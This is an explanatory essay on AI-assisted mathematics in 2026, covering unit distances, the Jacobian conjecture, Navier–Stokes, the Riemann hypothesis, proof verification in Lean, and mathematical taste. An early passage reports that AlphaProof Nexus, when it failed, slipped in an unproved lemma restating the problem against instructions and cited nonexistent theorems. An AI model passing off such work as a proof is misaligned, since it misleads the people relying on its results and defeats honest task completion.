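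Problem 125 is a good example of what it could do. Let *A* be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and let *B* be the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether sums of a number from *A* and a number from *B* always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to any large limit.

The proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. The largest number in *A* below 243 is 121, and the largest in *B* below 256 is 85, so sums of these smaller numbers are at most 206. Any sum that uses a larger number is at least 243, so every number from 207 to 242 is missing. AlphaProof Nexus showed that gaps at successive scales thin out the sums until their share falls below any fixed level. The argument is clever but short, and it needs little theory.

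Formal statements did not remove every ambiguity. The system first proved versions of two problems that used the wrong notion of density, and it had to solve them again after the researchers corrected the statements. When it failed, it often relied on an unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when told not to. It also cited theorems that do not exist. First Proof's referees found the same faults, but Lean rejects such proofs automatically.

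Tsoukalas and colleagues also tried 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on number patterns, and proved 44 of them, or 9%. Three months later, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (Adamczewski, 2026) reported that the best general-purpose model had settled 147 of the same 492, or 30%. The counting rules differed, since Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only conjectures that reviewers considered correctly formalized and previously unproved. But both used the same list, so the increase did not come from choosing easier problems.

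### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give only *n* − 1 pairs. He found that a square grid gives many more when it is scaled so that an unusually common distance equals one unit.

On a grid with whole-number coordinates, moving 1 across and 8 up covers a distance of √65, and so does moving 4 across and 7 up, because 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² = 65. Allowing for every direction, there are 16 such steps, so a point far from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in four ways, which gives 32 steps. Larger grids have room for numbers with still more ways, and the total number of pairs is at least

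*n*^(1 + *c* / log log *n*)

for some constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, which means that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs would eventually be smaller than *n* to that power. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times *n*^(4/3).

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and described it as a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, gives a simplified proof and their separate reactions. The model generated the mathematics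 in one attempt, and people then worked with an AI system to improve the writing.

The proof starts from another description of Erdős's grid. Its points are the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. In this system, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Taking one factor of each and multiplying gives steps of length √65:

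(2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*  and  (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*

Including another prime that factors this way, such as 17, doubles the number of choices. But it also makes the steps longer, so the grid has to be larger, which makes the gain in the exponent fade.

The OpenAI model replaced this system with larger ones. A number field is formed by adding roots of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions, and its degree measures how much larger it is. Adding *i*, for example, gives a field of degree 2. In a field of high degree, a single ordinary prime can split into many factors, which provides many choices at once. Erdős had in effect used more and more primes in a fixed field, whereas the model used a fixed set of primes in fields of ever higher degree.

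The integers of a field of degree 2*f* form a lattice in 2*f* dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and projects them onto the plane. The fields the model chose contain numbers that have size 1 in each of the field's natural projections. Adding such a number moves a lattice point only a short way, so the point often stays in the region, and its image in the plane moves by exactly one unit.

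Suppose the region contains about *P*^*f* points and each has about *u*^*f* such steps that stay inside, where *P* and *u* are fixed numbers greater than 1. With *n* = *P*^*f*, the number of steps per point is

*u*^*f* = *n*^(log *u* / log *P*)

This is a fixed power of *n*, so the exponent no longer approaches 1. The construction still needs infinitely many fields in which the chosen primes split and the lattice does not become too sparse. Decades earlier, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build suitable towers of fields.

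The simplified proof gives an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) raised it to 1.014114 by sharpening each step. Even with this exponent, doubling the guaranteed number of unit distances per point requires about 2 × 10²¹ times as many points. The result describes how the number of unit-distance pairs grows as points are added, and would not help anyone arrange a thousand points to get more such pairs.

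### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. It has an inverse if one can always recover the original list. Squaring has no inverse, because 3 and −3 both give 9.

In one variable, a nonzero derivative at a point guarantees that a map is reversible near that point. The corresponding quantity in several variables is the Jacobian determinant, which combines the derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The Jacobian conjecture is that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse if this determinant is a nonzero constant. In other words, a polynomial map that is reversible near every point should be reversible as a whole.

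In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced on X that the conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, whose title quotes the post. The map takes three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* to three numbers *P*, *Q* and *R*:

```
u = 1 + xy
v = 4 + 3xy

P = u³z + y²uv
Q = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²v
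R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Checking it takes two calculations. The first is the determinant of the nine derivatives, which is easy when *x* = 0:

```
        by x          by y    by z
P    3yz + 7y³         8y       1
Q    3z + 12y²          1       0
R        2              0       0
```

Only the product 1 × 1 × 2 contributes to this determinant, with a minus sign, so the determinant is −2 for all *y* and *z*. For other values of *x*, the algebra is longer, but every term containing a variable cancels, again leaving −2.

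The second calculation shows that three different points have the same image.

| Point (*x*, *y*, *z*) | *P* | *Q* | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4 | 3/2 − 39/8 + 27/8 = 0 | −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0 |

The map sends three points to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the map in Isabelle, another proof checker. They note that Alpöge's announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so people had at least some part in choosing what Claude worked on.

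This counterexample is easy to check, but a computer would be unlikely to find it by trying formulas at random. Terence Tao explains why in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, while the determinant of a typical map of this size has about 1,300 coefficients that would all have to be zero.

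Tao's post also gives a geometric explanation, which mathematicians worked out after the announcement. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, any of which could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same cubic. But if the cubic changes only slightly, one can still tell which factor was which, so the multiplication is locally reversible. With suitable restrictions, three ordinary coordinates describe the pairs, and multiplication becomes the map above, apart from a simple change of variables.

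The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, the case that Liu says experts mostly care about.

### OpenAI's releases of August and October

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results from an unreleased version of its model Astra, each with a proof in Lean. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection" of results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One result extends the acquaintance problem about Anna from two kinds of relationship to any number *k*. It shows that the number of people needed to guarantee three who all have the same relationship with one another grows faster than any fixed number to the power *k*. Others disprove a conjecture about infinite groups and prove a general theorem about quantum games. SiliconANGLE reports that Bloom rated the ten ahead of the unit distance result.

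OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per solution. He also pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success. The August release is therefore strong evidence of what Astra could do, but it is no evidence of Astra's success rate.

With its October release, OpenAI disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, by OpenAI's account, and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

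OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Most of them therefore probably did not depend on an enormous search or step-by-step human guidance. But OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders cannot check how much help the other prompts contained.

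Four days after the release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, together less than 5% of the total. By comparison, in Aletheia's sweep ten months earlier, more than two-thirds of the answers that mathematicians could mark were fundamentally flawed.

The results varied greatly in importance. One paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2, but mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region near real part 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The number theorist Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI said it had not obtained this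 result by its standard procedure, so three hours is probably a poor guide to how long it took.

Another paper addresses whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. According to the model's 62-page proof, no such algorithm exists. The proof depends on two other new results in the same release, so a mistake in either would leave the question open again.

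### Whether AI solves what people overlooked

The easiest way to discount these successes is to say that people had neglected the problems. If thousands of problems are open only because no suitable expert has spent a month on them, a system that tries them all will solve some without being especially able. Aletheia's results fit this explanation well. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Litt observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from working through entire lists of problems, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply.

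The unit distance problem had received wide attention. Noga Alon believes that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it, and Erdős offered $500 for an answer. But people had overlooked an approach. According to Bloom, success required a good mathematician to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős firmly believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know enough about them to finish.

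Even people who considered this approach had reasons to abandon it. Sawin calculated that generalising the grid to any other fixed field gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would help. Tsimerman had tried a family of fields of bounded degree, without success. He had also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

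Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together a month earlier to look for one. Nobody had a reason to. Her argument makes the result less impressive as reasoning, but deciding to look in an unpopular direction is also part of solving a problem.

Gowers suggests a way to measure how much the model had to find. Imagine the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits to write down and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

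2^*k* + *t*

because someone without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. One hint for the unit distance problem would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to try fields of increasing degree. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. He expects that it would be much longer for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related result on distinct distances, which relied on several surprising ideas. He was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, because a proof would probably have needed a major new idea.

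By this measure, each doubling of the search replaces only one more bit of hints. A system that tried every possibility would solve problems that need few hints and then stall. Gowers saw no obvious sign that the model explored possible hints less efficiently than people do, and he predicted that AI would soon solve many problems that could not be dismissed as easier than expected.

The October release supports that prediction. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples, so most did not depend on people having believed the wrong answer. The results also cover 90 of the top 500 problems in an AI-compiled ranking of the most important open problems in mathematics. Even if the model tried all 500, it had results on 18% of them, compared with about 8% of the others. If it succeeded mainly on problems nobody had looked at, it should have done worse on the famous ones. However, the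 ranking is not a mathematician's, and OpenAI may have spent more computation on famous problems.

Selection can exaggerate how often a system succeeds, but it cannot explain how the system found a particular proof. Arul Shankar read the model's narration of its work on unit distances and found that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples and moved quickly through ideas from many areas. When it reached the crucial idea, it slowed down and developed the proof methodically. It had apparently recognised a promising idea before the proof was complete, which a blind search cannot do. But this was one success among an unknown number of attempts, and Wood notes that the result does not reflect all the times AI systems have claimed proofs and been wrong.

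## Long proofs of famous problems: how much work, and how much human guidance

An average result in OpenAI's October 2026 release took a few hours' worth of model thinking. Famous problems have taken people far longer. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly alone, before announcing a proof in 1993, then needed another year and Richard Taylor's help to repair a gap in it. About a hundred mathematicians spent half a century on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry.

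Between September and November 2026, AI systems played a large part in settling problems as famous as these. Whether they did the work of a research programme depends on what one measures. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took years but fills only about 130 journal pages, while the classification of finite simple groups fills more than 10,000. A system could also complete a very long proof without inventing a concept or choosing its own approach. Proof length, time taken, new concepts and the system's autonomy therefore need separate scores.

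### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, asks in effect whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it may not, because the fluid's speed can become infinite at some point within a finite time. Infinite speed is impossible in nature, as Scientific American notes, so the equations would then no longer describe a real fluid.

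Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its search on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. OpenAI used an unreleased model, ran roughly 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on parts of the task) and put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that the search took 88 hours. Willison calculated that the agents' 300 billion tokens of output would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

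If all the agents ran for the full 88 hours, they worked 880,000 hours between them. A person working 2,000 hours a year would take 440 years to work that many hours. This overstates how much the agents got done, because thousands of copies of one model probably repeated a lot of each other's work. Still, the total is closer to the hours spent on a large research programme than to the few hours one person might work in an afternoon.

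The human part began years earlier, when Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa were trying to make the equations of fluid motion break down by applying an external force, something like a carefully designed stirring of the fluid. Tao (2026) explains that their method adds small, rapid ripples to an existing flow. The slower motion amplifies the ripples exponentially until they dominate the flow, and then the method adds finer ripples and repeats the process. But their force was rough, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one.

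Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge began using this method with language models about a year before OpenAI's announcement. Scientific American reports that progress was slow until 15 August, when they showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, break down. *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (Tao, 2026) presents this as building on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work.

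OpenAI's proof also uses a smooth external force. Buckmaster alleged that the company had tackled the problem after learning about the method he and Alpöge were using, which OpenAI denied. Whether this happened matters for judging the agents' autonomy as well as for credit, because being told which approach is promising can save most of the search. Quanta Magazine describes the agents as autonomous but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The New York Times reports that the researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents.

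On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force at all. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the strategy as one that experts had expected to work. It starts from a flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales. The equations allow each repetition to be half the size of the last, twice as fast and a quarter as long. If the first lasts one second, then all of them together last

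1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 seconds

and by then the speed has doubled infinitely many times. A computer can find only an approximate pattern of this kind, so the proof uses rigorous error bounds to show that an exact one lies nearby. The two mathematicians released a Lean version too. Tao calls the paper technically readable but thinks it still needs a proper professional write-up.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

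Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis using a random model in which each whole number *x* above 2 has a probability of 1/ln *x* of being prime, independently of the others. The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from the model's prediction by at most about √*n*. There are about 10^38 primes below 10^40, so the prediction would be off by no more than roughly 10^20, ignoring smaller factors.

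The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI's model proved in October, allows a larger error of about *n*^(7/8), or 10^35 in this example. Nobody had previously proved that the error stays below *n* raised to any fixed power less than 1. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this one.

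Experts had expected such a proof to require new concepts, but it uses hidden connections between old ones. It relies partly on techniques from Alexander Dunn and Radziwiłł, and Dunn called it a "surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". This is less than Wiles did, but the common explanation that AI succeeds on neglected problems does not apply here. Number theorists had certainly not neglected this one, and the ideas were available for any of them to combine.

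OpenAI did not use its standard procedure to obtain this proof, so the fact that most of its October results came from a single prompt does not reliably show how much help the model had here.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate copies vet its approaches. It soon gave up on the hypothesis and worked on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised that lower bound to 67.2%. The people involved did little more than tell it to keep going, though two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work afterwards.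 James Maynard saw no way to prove the hypothesis with these methods.

Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis three months later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length. The announcement includes a timeline that starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends 41 days later with a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which also covers the functions that govern primes in regular sequences, such as the numbers ending in 7.

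The proof descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who worked in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Mathematicians had proved the Riemann hypothesis in that setting long ago. Stepanov counted points by building a polynomial that is zero many times at each one. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero 20 times at each point, there can be at most 50 points.

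Differentiating detects repeated zeros, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided Claude to the right analogous situation. Those ideas led them to consider imitating repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* links for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, so a sum up to a trillion would need a million links.

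Specialists could understand little of this sketch. One told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, that it "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the code with a four-page note and no paper.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean that people have ever written. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks from the first day. The proof uses Mathlib's existing definition of the hypothesis and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separately written checker called nanoda accepted it after 28 minutes,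 and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes.

Using several checkers mattered because, as Aaronson points out, bugs in Lean's kernel have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. According to the Lean community blog, con-leche and a further checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. The community also ran the checks on an exported copy, so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

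### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, for instance when they run a neural network. The method taught in school takes about *n*³ steps for two *n* × *n* tables. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method to blocks within larger tables lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

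Later work reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to fall to 2. OpenAI's model proved that the true value is 9/4. Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes two stages. In October, OpenAI published a faster method, which outside researchers have since re-proved. On 24 November, it released a proof that no method can have a smaller exponent, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

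| Method | Exponent | Extra work when *n* doubles |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best before October 2026 | 2.37 | 5.2 times |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 4.8 times |

The second stage is more surprising because a lower limit has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, whereas showing that a fast method exists only requires describing it. The answer has *n*² entries, so the exponent can't be below 2, and until November no one had proved that it was any higher. The proof therefore probably contains a new technique. The exponent applies to extremely large tables, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use.

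### Scoring the cases

In the table below, "high" means comparable to Wiles's work or the classification. For autonomy, it means that people supplied no mathematical guidance.

| Case | Length | Duration | New concepts | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Medium: 130 pages | High: eight years | High | Human work |
| Finite simple groups | High: over 10,000 pages | High: half a century | High | Human work |
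| Navier–Stokes, with a force | Medium: about 100 pages, OpenAI told Buckmaster | Low: 88 hours | Unknown | Medium: people passed on key ideas |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Medium: a rough paper | Medium: part of a year-long collaboration | Low: an expected strategy | Low: two experts took part |
| Quasi-Riemann | Medium: experts can follow it | Unknown | Low: a synthesis of known ideas | Unknown |
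| Riemann | High: 17 million lines | Low: about six weeks | Medium: new ideas, not yet digested | Medium: an expert chose the approach |
| Matrix multiplication | Unknown | Low: weeks between the two halves | Probably high | Unknown |

None of the AI proofs scores high on every measure. The low scores for duration matter least, because taking years is a limitation of human research rather than an achievement. Wiles had to learn whole fields and try approaches one after another. A model has already learned much of the literature, and thousands of copies can try different approaches at once. AI systems can now complete projects that involve as much work as a research programme.

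The scores for new concepts are the most likely to change. In early December, Alpöge announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory and said that the key had been finding "the right definition". Woit (2026) writes in *The Singularity* that he could not find the definition in the announcement. If other mathematicians find the definition as useful as Alpöge does, AI will have contributed to a part of research that neither contests nor First Proof can test.

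### How much the human guide mattered

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have proved the hypothesis by itself, because the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The August attempt seems to support this. Claude gave up when it had encouragement but no mathematical direction, and succeeded when Alpöge directed it.

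But more than the guidance had changed by November. Anthropic may have been using a better model, and OpenAI had published the result that begins Alpöge's timeline. The amount of computation could also have been very different. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation he used. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, Frank Calegari, writing as Persiflage (2026), says he can't tell how much of Alpöge's success comes from skill with AI systems and how much from access to better models and more computation.

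Gowers measures a problem's difficulty by the number of bits in the hints a solver would need. Alpöge gave Claude few hints, telling it roughly which two ideas to combine and where to apply them. But number theory has a great many pairs of ideas, and if a hint picks out one pair in a million, it is worth 20 bits. Without it, a system might have to search a million times as widely, so a few sentences from the right person can replace a large amount of computation.

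The guidance cannot explain all the work that followed. According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI*, Alpöge is still trying to absorb the mathematics in the proof, so he can't have supplied the parts he doesn't yet understand. He also credits Claude with tens of surprising steps, such as the length it suggested for the chain of theta lifts. He works for Anthropic, so his praise calls for some caution, but the code is so long and the work was so fast that it is hard to see how a person could have done most of it.

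The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that Claude can do advanced mathematics once someone has pointed it in a good direction, but much weaker evidence that it can find that direction itself. To separate the two, Anthropic could give the same model the same budget without Alpöge's hints, or have several other number theorists guide it on their own problems. A model that succeeded only with Alpöge would be less general than one that succeeded with any competent specialist.

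### What an unreadable proof contributes

Alpöge also has a version that the AI wrote in ordinary language. It is more than 250,000 pages long, and he calls it an "unreadable travesty of 'slop'". Someone who read ten pages an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need more than twelve and a half years to finish it.

Even so, the proof immediately settled more than one question. Many number theory papers prove results that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalized form, and those results now hold unconditionally. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test of whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to be right only if the generalized hypothesis was true. People can now rely on that guarantee without understanding the new proof, and a later theorem by Eric Bach shows that a 100-digit number needs at most about 106,000 rounds of the test.

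It also changes what people should work on. Mathematicians no longer need to look for a zero off the critical line. A number theorist who wants a readable proof knows that one approach works, which is a considerable advantage. Contestants have the same advantage because they know their problems can be solved. Because Lean has checked every lemma separately, people can use the ones they need and ignore the rest.

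The proof still lacks an explanation. Wiles's proof mattered far beyond Fermat's Last Theorem because others could learn his method, and by 2001 they had extended it to prove the full conjecture, of which he had needed only a part. Mathematicians can't do the same with this proof unless they can find its method in 17 million lines. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede go further and argue that a proof must by definition be shareable and intelligible, and give people insight. In an earlier essay, *After Math* (2026), they ask whether answers to the hardest questions in mathematics could "solve" it in the way people say that computers solved chess.

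A drawback of their definition is that Alpöge's code would not have been a proof in November but could become one next year, without anyone changing a line, simply because people had learned to read it. It seems clearer to say that he and Claude proved the theorem but have not yet explained it. Calegari also distinguishes proving from explaining. He compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and concludes, "Now the work on RH can begin."

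The number theorist Brian Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one does not fully understand. A reader of Calegari's blog replied that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, yet mathematicians accept it. The comparison is only partly fair, because specialists wrote each part of the classification and could answer questions about it, whereas nobody had read large parts of the Riemann proof when it came out. But no computer has checked the whole classification, and mathematicians accepted it while it still contained a serious gap, which they closed only in 2004. The unread Lean proof is better evidence that a theorem is true than thousands of pages that different people have each partly read.

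Aaronson expects the explanation to take years, while Alpöge expects a massive simplification, "likely immediately". There was some progress within two weeks. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk on the proof, which the mathematics magazine Plus covers in *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Which obstacles have fallen

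Consistency, one of the obstacles that Litt listed in 2025, is clearly no longer an obstacle for work that Lean can check. Con-leche accepted 1,468,418 declarations in the Riemann proof, including the library material the proof uses. A solver that made one uncorrected mistake per million declarations would have only a 23% chance of getting them all right. Claude did not need to be that reliable, because Lean rejected whatever was wrong and Claude could try again.

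Limited context has mattered less than it seemed it would. No model can hold 17 million lines at once, but the code consists of 175,187 modules, averaging about 100 lines each, that can use one another's results as lemmas. Litt was more worried about whether models can become familiar with a new concept, and a proof built mainly from existing theory is a weak test of that.

Scarce training data did not prevent success either. These theorems had no earlier proofs to imitate, and the quasi-Riemann proof shows that a model can do much more than add a step or two to similar published work. But number theory and fluid equations have large literatures, so this is weaker evidence about fields with hardly any literature.

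AI has only partly shown that it can plan long proofs. Claude suggested how long the chain of theta lifts should be, and a person or a model had to divide the work into thousands of lemmas that fit together. But in both the Riemann and the Navier–Stokes work, people chose or passed along some of the main ideas. The matrix multiplication proof might be a better example of unaided planning, but OpenAI has not disclosed how its model found it.

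AI systems have hardly been tested on work where success has no clear measure. In all these cases, mathematicians had stated a precise question decades earlier, and Lean could confirm the answer. It was also already clear that problems such as the Riemann hypothesis were worth solving. A system choosing its own problems would have to judge which ones deserve a week of 10,000 agents' time, and a proof checker can't assess that choice.

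## Choosing problems and judging what matters

In 1978, the mathematician John McKay noticed that 196,884 is 196,883 + 1. The first number is a coefficient of the *j*-function, a highly symmetrical function that number theorists had studied for about a century. The second comes from the Monster, an enormous group of symmetries that nobody had yet proved to exist. Apart from a trivial one-dimensional case, 196,883 is the smallest number of dimensions in which the Monster can act. Nobody knew of a reason for the two numbers to be related.

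John Thompson found that the next coefficients fitted too:

| Coefficient of the *j*-function | Sum of dimensions in which the Monster can act |
|---|---|
| 196,884 | 1 + 196,883 |
| 21,493,760 | 1 + 196,883 + 21,296,876 |
| 864,299,970 | 2 × 1 + 2 × 196,883 + 21,296,876 + 842,609,326 |

Mathematicians see so many numbers that one match could be a coincidence, but three sums with so few terms are much harder to dismiss. Thompson suggested building similar series from other numbers attached to the Monster's symmetries. John Conway and Simon Norton did so in 1979 and conjectured that each series was a special function of the same kind as *j*. They called the connection monstrous moonshine.

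Richard Borcherds proved the conjecture in 1992. By then, attempts to explain it had produced a new kind of algebra that physicists also use. In 2010, physicists noticed a similar match for a different group, which started another round of research. The proof was a great achievement, but the conjecture had pointed people to a connection between two subjects long before anyone could prove it. *Mathematical conjecture generation using machine intelligence* (2023) gives McKay's observation as an example of how good conjectures shape later work.

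A calculator can check McKay's equation, but deciding that it deserved attention took skill. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) describes the same difficulty for computers, which can generate a million relationships between mathematical objects but need a way to choose the few worth calling conjectures.

### What mathematicians mean by taste

In his 1908 lecture *Mathematical Creation*, Henri Poincaré argued that anyone can combine known facts in endless new ways, but most of the combinations are useless. "Invention is discernment, choice," he said. He described spending a fortnight trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist, then showing during a sleepless night that they did. Later, as he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly felt certain that the functions were connected with non-Euclidean geometry, which he checked only when he got home. Poincaré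 thought his unconscious mind had tried many combinations, and only those that appealed to his sense of beauty had reached his attention.

Taste also includes judging what other mathematicians need. Thurston recalls in his essay on proof and progress that he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. People began to leave the field, and he thought this was partly because his papers gave them results but not his way of thinking. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining the ideas and helping others use them.

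In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Gowers distinguishes mathematicians who solve problems mainly to understand mathematics better from those who want to understand it mainly to solve more problems. He defends the second group, which includes many combinatorialists, against the charge that their results are unrelated. In his view, their theorems are often connected by general principles that nobody states as theorems.

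The acquaintance problem, for example, asks for a large group of people with no five mutual acquaintances and no five mutual strangers. Erdős's method is to toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they are acquainted. Eleven people contain 462 groups of five, and each has a 1 in 512 chance of being all acquaintances or all strangers. The expected number of such groups is 462 ÷ 512, or about 0.9. Since this is less than one, at least one outcome of the tosses must contain none. Eleven is a poor result, because mathematicians know examples with 42 people. But choosing at random when one cannot construct an example became one of the most useful methods in combinatorics. Someone who judged the proof only by its number would have missed the importance of its method.

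Neither an olympiad nor a list of open problems tests the ability to choose problems and judge what matters, because other people have already judged the questions. They have screened even the less interesting problems on a list. Litt told Epoch AI that for him, a "mildly interesting" conjecture is one that somebody has stated in print and that really interested at least one person. Ideally, someone has also spent at least a few hours on it.

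### Programs that propose conjectures

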